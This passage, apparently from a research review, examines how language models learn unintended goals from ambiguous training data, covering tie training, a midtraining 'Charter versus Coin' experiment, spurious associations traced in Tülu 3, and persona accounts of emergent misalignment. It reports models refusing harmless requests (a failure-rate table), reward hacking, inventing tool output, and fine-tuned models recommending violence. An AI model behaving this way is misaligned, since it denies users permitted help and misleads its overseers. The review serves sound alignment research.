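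The clean test is needed because a model that switched from "longer is better" to "shorter is better" would do well when the correlation reverses while still using length. With a linear model and 1,000 ordinary pairs, accuracy on the clean test was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with the 100 ties on which the model had the strongest preference. Using all 500 ties raised it to 81.1%, but accuracy on data like the training data fell from 86.0% to 84.2% because the spurious features were useful there.

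The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B to recommend hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance and star rating, plus some fixed noise, while seven other details, such as the building's age, were only correlated with it. With the correlations reversed, accuracy was 92.1% using 500 selected ties and 74.6% using 500 random ones. In a second task, the safer of two responses usually had more emojis in training, and the corresponding scores were 68.4% and 59.3%. In both tasks the researchers could construct ties by editing the spurious features directly, which is much harder with natural text.

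A variant called *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels the response in the usual winning style as the loser when two responses tie, instead of picking the loser at random. This cancels the style's average advantage at the start of training but does not remove the part of the advantage that comes from the style's correlation with factual accuracy.

### What the developer must know in advance

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Effect on other cues |
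|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | a description that makes the model show the behaviour | little benefit expected |
| Consistency training | matching prompts with and without the cue | some, depending on the method and model |
| Tie training | equally good responses that differ in the cue | can reduce reliance on other features that differ within ties |
| GRASP | a varied task and a dominant unwanted feature | can find an unnamed feature, but may miss weaker ones |

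Inoculation prompting depends most on an accurate description of the unwanted behaviour. In the review experiment, instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much worse. Riché and colleagues relax this requirement by training a removable set of weights on examples of the behaviour, then keeping it attached and fixed while the model learns the task. This also works when no prompt can produce the behaviour. In one test, models trained on French text in a cipher learned French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas inoculation prompting failed to stop them from learning it. The developer still needs examples of the unwanted behaviour.

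Tie training requires less specific knowledge if people can recognize equally good responses without knowing which features mislead the model. According to one reply to the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, ties reduce the weight on any spurious feature that differs between the responses. Ties cannot correct a mistake that the people judging them also make. If a careful reader considers two answers equally good because both contain the same convincing error, the tie does not train the model to stop making that error.

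## Judging whether the findings carry over to the goals of large models

The coin experiment is now a standard illustration of how an AI system could acquire the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its example of goal misgeneralization and describes the agent as going to the coin's old location.

That summary may misdescribe what the agent learned. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent kept going past the coin's old location, so "move right" fits its behaviour better. The learned goal is hard to name even in a simple platform game, and it will be harder to name in a language model.

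Bengio and colleagues use the coin to explain an idea, not to estimate a risk. They say there is too little evidence to determine whether and how the tendencies of today's systems would scale and generalize to a loss of human control. Using the coin experiment to predict what a large model will learn requires a longer argument:

1. Training leaves an intended rule and an unintended one that earn the same reward.
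2. Measurable properties, such as availability, decide which rule the model learns.
3. Researchers can estimate those properties for the goals a large model might learn.
4. The preference seen in small models holds in larger ones and after extensive pretraining.

A prediction that a large model will learn the wrong goal depends on all four premises, while the weaker claim that it could do so depends on little more than the first.

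### Whether training leaves two rules equally rewarded

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a language-model version of perfect confounding. Their model assigns crews to trading runs in an invented world and can act on either of two motives. "Charter" means following a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns that never mentions cost, while "Coin" means choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained the model on documents about dispatchers with one of these motives, a step called midtraining. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice.

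The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters), was fine-tuned on examples that fitted both motives. When the motives later conflicted, it chose the Charter crew 90% of the time if it had seen Charter documents before fine-tuning, and the Coin crew 92% of the time if it had seen Coin documents. The earlier documents therefore determined which motive the model followed.

One objection is that real training data rarely confound two motives so completely, and a few exceptions may be enough to separate them. The same experiment supports this, since replacing 164 of the assignments (2%) with examples that favoured the opposing motive reduced Charter choices from 90% to 13% in the Charter model and Coin choices from 92% to 46% in the Coin model.

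But exceptions help only if they favour the intended motive. If the developers wanted the Charter motive, the 2% turned the model away from it, and a few mislabelled examples could do the same. Ordinary conversation would not have revealed the change, because the Charter model still described and endorsed the Charter about as often as before. Most of these results come from a single run per condition in one invented task, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the reversal.

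Developers also can't always supply exceptions. Some situations that would separate two goals call for answers that nobody can check, so developers can't include them in training with a correct reward.

### What ambiguous training data permit

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this problem into a formal result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a model learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then earn the same reward. They give different answers only when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

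The result uses three definitions, in which *U* is the goal that training rewards and *Ũ* is another goal:

- Training is **ambiguous** between *U* and *Ũ* if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
- *Ũ* **diverges substantially** from *U* if there is some situation in which every policy that is optimal for *Ũ* does very badly by *U*.
- An agent **misgeneralizes its goal** if it is optimal for *U* in training, but in new situations is optimal for *Ũ* and does very badly by *U*.

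If a training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, and training is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. This is because an agent that pursues *Ũ* everywhere is also optimal for *U* in training, so the method may produce it.

The theorem shows only that misgeneralization "may" occur, so the probability could be one in a billion or 99%. It also assumes that the training method does not rule out any optimal agent. Real training strongly favours some solutions, as when almost every image network relied on colour rather than shape, and this could make misgeneralization nearly certain or nearly impossible. In the dispatch experiment, the same ambiguous assignments produced a Charter model in one case and a Coin model in the other, and the theorem allows both outcomes.

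Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn their pattern, every optimal agent will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. The two rules no longer tie in that case because the unintended one scores higher, as colour did in standard Colored MNIST.

### Whether measurable properties decide the outcome

To predict that a model will learn the wrong goal, rather than only that it may, a researcher needs to know what determines which goal it learns when several fit the training data equally well. In small networks, a cue's availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input) often determines whether the network relies on it. There is some evidence that a large model's state before fine-tuning also helps predict the outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded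 language models' internal activations on a set of test questions before fine-tuning the models on a narrow task. From those activations, they could predict how well aligned the models' answers to the questions would be afterwards.

The outcome also depends on the training method. Baines and colleagues gave another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the Charter documents and then taught it the ambiguous task in different ways. After supervised fine-tuning, it had a 34% advantage over a control model in choosing the Charter crew. After reinforcement learning with no written reasoning, the advantage was only 8%, and both models came to prefer the cheapest crew. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it often discussed the Charter, sometimes in phrases it had seen only during midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

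Most experiments with planted cues use supervised learning, so their rankings of features may not hold for a model trained by reinforcement learning. A defender of the transfer argument can fairly reply that the training method is one more property to measure, but the experiments would then need to be repeated with reinforcement learning before anyone could rely on their rankings for such a model.

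### Whether researchers can estimate those properties for a goal

In an artificial dataset, the researcher knows both features and can calculate how available each one is. Lovering and colleagues measured something similar in language models by counting the bits needed to transmit a grammatical feature. The same method could in principle compare two specified goals, such as "solve the problem" and "satisfy the grader", if researchers could label enough situations according to each goal.

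The goals a large model might learn have no obvious limit, and the relevant feature can be hard to find even after a failure is discovered. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 often rejects correct sums. Asked "Is 2+5=7?", it said no in all 20 attempts. It also said no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They tried dozens of wordings and found no clear pattern in syntax or formatting.

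Comparing two named goals doesn't require a complete list of the goals a model could have learned, but it supports a conclusion about only those two. The model may have learned a third goal that the comparison didn't include.

### Whether the preference holds across scale and pretraining

Larger models also seem to learn accidental associations. The open model Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same supervised data. Murray and colleagues measured three unintended associations in each version and found that every version had learned them. The smallest followed them most consistently, but size otherwise had no clear effect. The 2% result in the dispatch experiment also held in models from 12 to 110 billion parameters.

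*Which* rule a model learns is much less stable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), checkpoints from different points in pretraining were fine-tuned on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned on unrelated questions and others became slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly from one checkpoint to another. In the dispatch task, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did not respond to the midtraining documents at any dose tried, although larger Gemma models did.

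These results are still consistent with a weaker form of the premise, that models of many sizes pick up unintended rules from their data. But a ranking of rules measured in one model is poor evidence of the ranking in another, particularly if their pretraining differed.

### The closest test on real data

The strongest evidence that planted-cue experiments resemble ordinary training comes from data in which nobody planted a cue. Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and developers usually assemble the data for it from separate sets that each teach one behaviour. Murray and colleagues use the term "chunky post-training" for cases in which the model ties a behaviour to an accidental feature of the set that taught it. Tülu 3 suited their study because the research institute Ai2, which developed it, released all of its training data, including about 940,000 supervised examples.

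The researchers built two tools, SURF to find failures and TURF to trace them to the training data. In SURF, one language model writes prompts that combine attributes such as "in Russian" or "about cars", and another scores the tested model's responses for a specified failure. Attributes from high-scoring prompts become more likely in the next round. TURF finds the 1,000 training responses that most resemble the faulty part of an answer and counts the attributes their prompts share.

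Formal words like "elucidate" sometimes led Tülu 3 to answer questions about language with a program. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Of the 1,000 most similar training responses, 831 came from prompts with very formal vocabulary.

LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, led the language model Tülu 3 to invent tool output. One maths dataset made up 6.8% of the model's supervised training data. LaTeX appeared in 23% of that dataset's prompts but in only 0.07% of prompts in the other maths datasets, and 65% of the dataset's responses used SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it writes SymPy code it sometimes makes up the result. When LaTeX was added to maths questions without changing their meaning, SymPy use rose by 50% and accuracy fell.

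A change of format could make questions harder for any model, so another test compared Tülu 3 with Qwen2-7B, which had not trained on Tülu 3's data. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while Qwen2-7B's results hardly changed.

The rejection of true facts is the case most like a planted cue. About 250 training examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, such as a question asking when James Watt invented the airplane. After training, it also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Every question in that format in the training examples contained a false claim, so "reject false claims" and "reject questions in this format" fitted the examples equally well.

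### What the changes in example counts show

To test whether the training examples caused models to reject true claims, Murray and colleagues trained new models on different numbers of examples of rejecting false claims and accepting true ones. Models rejected fewer true claims when the training data had fewer rejections or more acceptances. The added acceptances work like conflict examples. All the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so they kept the intended skill.

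The 250 examples were part of a set of about 11,000 that trained the model to push back against users. Leaving out the whole set lowered the general rate of rejection, so counting only the examples with the exact cue would have missed part of the cause.

A second experiment used a harmless phrase. In Tülu 3's data, 93% of answers to two-part maths problems ended with a phrase expressing hope that the answer was correct. Models never used the phrase when the researchers removed it from the training data, which rules out pretraining as its source. When the researchers mixed examples with and without the phrase, its frequency rose and fell with the share of examples that contained it.

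We can learn little about reinforcement learning from these experiments, because the researchers varied only supervised data. They did compare Tülu 3 after supervised training, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The later stages strengthened some associations and weakened others, generally without removing them, and the researchers found no way to predict which would happen. The results show that accidental associations can persist through reinforcement learning, but they don't show how often reinforcement learning creates them.

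OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward meant to give ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality apparently also favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same task. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

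During training, creature words became more common with the Nerdy prompt and, by nearly the same proportion, without it. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's outputs as supervised training data helped the habit spread. The model ignored the prompt that should have limited the behaviour, whereas a planted cue usually makes a model attend to something it should ignore.

The frontier models of late 2025 had similar failures. For each SURF search, the table shows what share of its 75 prompts produced the failure.

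| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Ignoring the user's other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Unneeded maths | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
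| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

SURF had spent many rounds looking for prompts that cause failures, so these rates don't measure how often the models fail in normal use. Rewording the prompts made little difference, but adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced failures in Claude models. The developers' training data are private, so the link between these models' failures and particular training sets is inferred from Tülu 3.

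### When a shortcut counts as a goal

All of these failures could be habits, which are fixed responses to a trigger. A system with a goal instead adapts its actions to reach the same outcome when circumstances change. The difference matters for safety because such a system may find a way around an obstacle that would usually stop a habit.

A model that always answers A, whatever that option contains, has a habit. The maze agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues are closer to having a goal, because they reached the corner or the dish in mazes with different walls, which no fixed sequence of moves could have achieved. The coin agent is in between, because it got past varied obstacles but had no destination.

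In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goal-like behaviour in the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a text map of a small grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. Some grids contained a key, which the model picked up automatically when it stepped on the key's square.

| Grid | Use of the key | Runs in which the agent took the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
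|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door on the route | needed | 100% | 100% |
| No door | none | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short paths, key on one | none | 67.3% | 71.4% (75.5% without the key) |

When there was no door, 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves were towards the useless key. More than 97% of its moves were optimal, so these detours made up only about 2% of all moves. The key had more influence when the agent could collect it without a detour, which suggests that the agent had a weak preference for the key, usually outweighed by its assigned goal.

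The two-path result would be more convincing if it were reported with the share of runs without a key that took the same path, because the agent might have favoured that side anyway. Arghal and colleagues also report that runs with and without the key were quite different, but random variation between two equally good paths could produce that difference too.

The agent's attraction to keys resembles the behavior of agents in the earlier game, which collected more keys than they could use, but it has a different source. Those agents had earned rewards by using keys in that game. GPT-OSS-20B was not trained on these grids, and the researchers suspect that it had already learned to associate keys with progress in games generally. If so, its preference for keys is left over from earlier training rather than a proxy learned from reward in this task.

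Behaviour alone can also mislead, because an agent with the right goal may have a wrong map of its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from a mistaken map. Interventions gave weaker support for this explanation, because replacing activations changed the agent's moves only when the researchers replaced them in every layer at once. The model may therefore not act on the map reconstructed by the probe.

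A useful test of a suspected goal is whether a model still pursues it when doing so becomes more expensive. Baines and colleagues tested this by raising the price of the Charter crew relative to the cheapest one. The model given ambiguous fine-tuning kept choosing the Charter crew as the price rose, while the model trained with the 2% of conflicting examples gave it up more readily. Persisting despite the higher price is more goal-like, but each test was a single decision, and neither model had to find a new way to comply with the Charter when the usual one was blocked.

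### Broad traits as a rival explanation

Experiments with planted cues treat learning as a choice between rules about the input, such as "read the digit" and "read the colour". According to a rival account, large models often generalize through broad traits, so training on a narrow task changes the persona, or character, that the model adopts, which then affects its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

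The main evidence is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as recommending violence, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

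The broad misalignment did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the intent the answers imply. They also produced the effect with number sequences that often contained numbers like 666, written by a model under instructions to be evil.

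The effect also appears outside datasets built to produce it. Murray and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues as an example, and its title indicates that the misalignment came from reward hacking in production reinforcement learning.

Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and not directed at a goal. A simple cue dataset would probably not have predicted emergent misalignment, because such datasets test a model on the task it was trained for, and the surprising answers were about other subjects.

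Experiments on models' internals support the persona account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the original model produced rates of up to 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues could also raise or lower misalignment by adjusting individual features. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations rely on subjectively defined changes to a model's internals.

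### Whether a persona can be a cue

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reply that emergent misalignment is itself a form of shortcut learning, with the persona as the spurious cue. They write a model's answers as a mixture:

*P*(answer | prompt) = Σ *P*(answer | prompt, persona) × *P*(persona | prompt), summed over personas

Suppose a malicious persona gives harmful answers to 60% of ordinary questions and the other personas give none. If fine-tuning raises the malicious persona's share from 0.1% to a third on every prompt, harmful answers rise from 0.06% to 20%, even on subjects missing from the training data. In the insecure-code data, the flawed code and the malicious persona are perfectly confounded because they always occur together. The teaching examples break this link by keeping the flawed code but changing the persona.

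Models may also learn the broad change because training finds it more easily than the narrow one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes this argument to a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that fitted the training data as well while staying better aligned outside that task.

But the persona, unlike a planted colour, is a property of the answers that researchers have to infer, so they cannot test its effect just by changing the input. Attempts to remove it have also had different results. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues eliminated the misalignment by blocking part of the training gradient, while a similar step in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* left it at 26.6%. This may be because the first method took its direction from the weights of an already fine-tuned model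 and the second from the activations of the original model.

Broad traits do not fully explain the results either. In one version of the dispatch experiment, the documents described all seven Charter rules, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model both fully learned those five. If they had learned a general trait of following the Charter, they should have followed the other two rules almost as well. Baines and colleagues found that the documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and only from 26% to 37% in the Gemma model.

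Surface features matter in emergent misalignment too. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked it to format its answers like code. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. A model can therefore learn a broad trait and still express it mainly when a prompt resembles the training data.

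### A checklist for claims of transfer

Someone who claims that a result from coloured digits or a maze applies to a large model's goals should be able to do the following:

1. **Name both goals** and describe a situation in which they lead to different actions. "The model might want something else" is too vague to test.

2. **Look for conflict examples in every stage of training**, including pretraining, and check which goal they favour. If they favour the unintended goal, the problem is a wrong training signal and the coin experiment is the wrong comparison.

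3. **Match the training method.** A result from supervised fine-tuning needs a repeat with reinforcement learning before it supports a claim about a model trained that way.

4. **Make the prediction in advance.** Measure availability, or whatever property is supposed to decide the outcome, in the large model before training it. An account that could explain either result afterwards has not predicted anything.

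5. **Test for a goal as well as a habit.** Move the target, block the usual route and raise the cost of the suspected goal. Then check that the system understood the new situation, since a confused system can look like one with a different goal.

6. **Test unrelated tasks, with and without the training format.** If the behaviour appears on subjects that have nothing to do with the cue, a broad trait may explain it better. If it appears only in the training format, a general safety test could miss it.

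7. **Repeat the experiment on other sizes, checkpoints and random seeds, and report every run.** If the preferred rule changes between checkpoints of the same model, an average over them could hide two opposite results.
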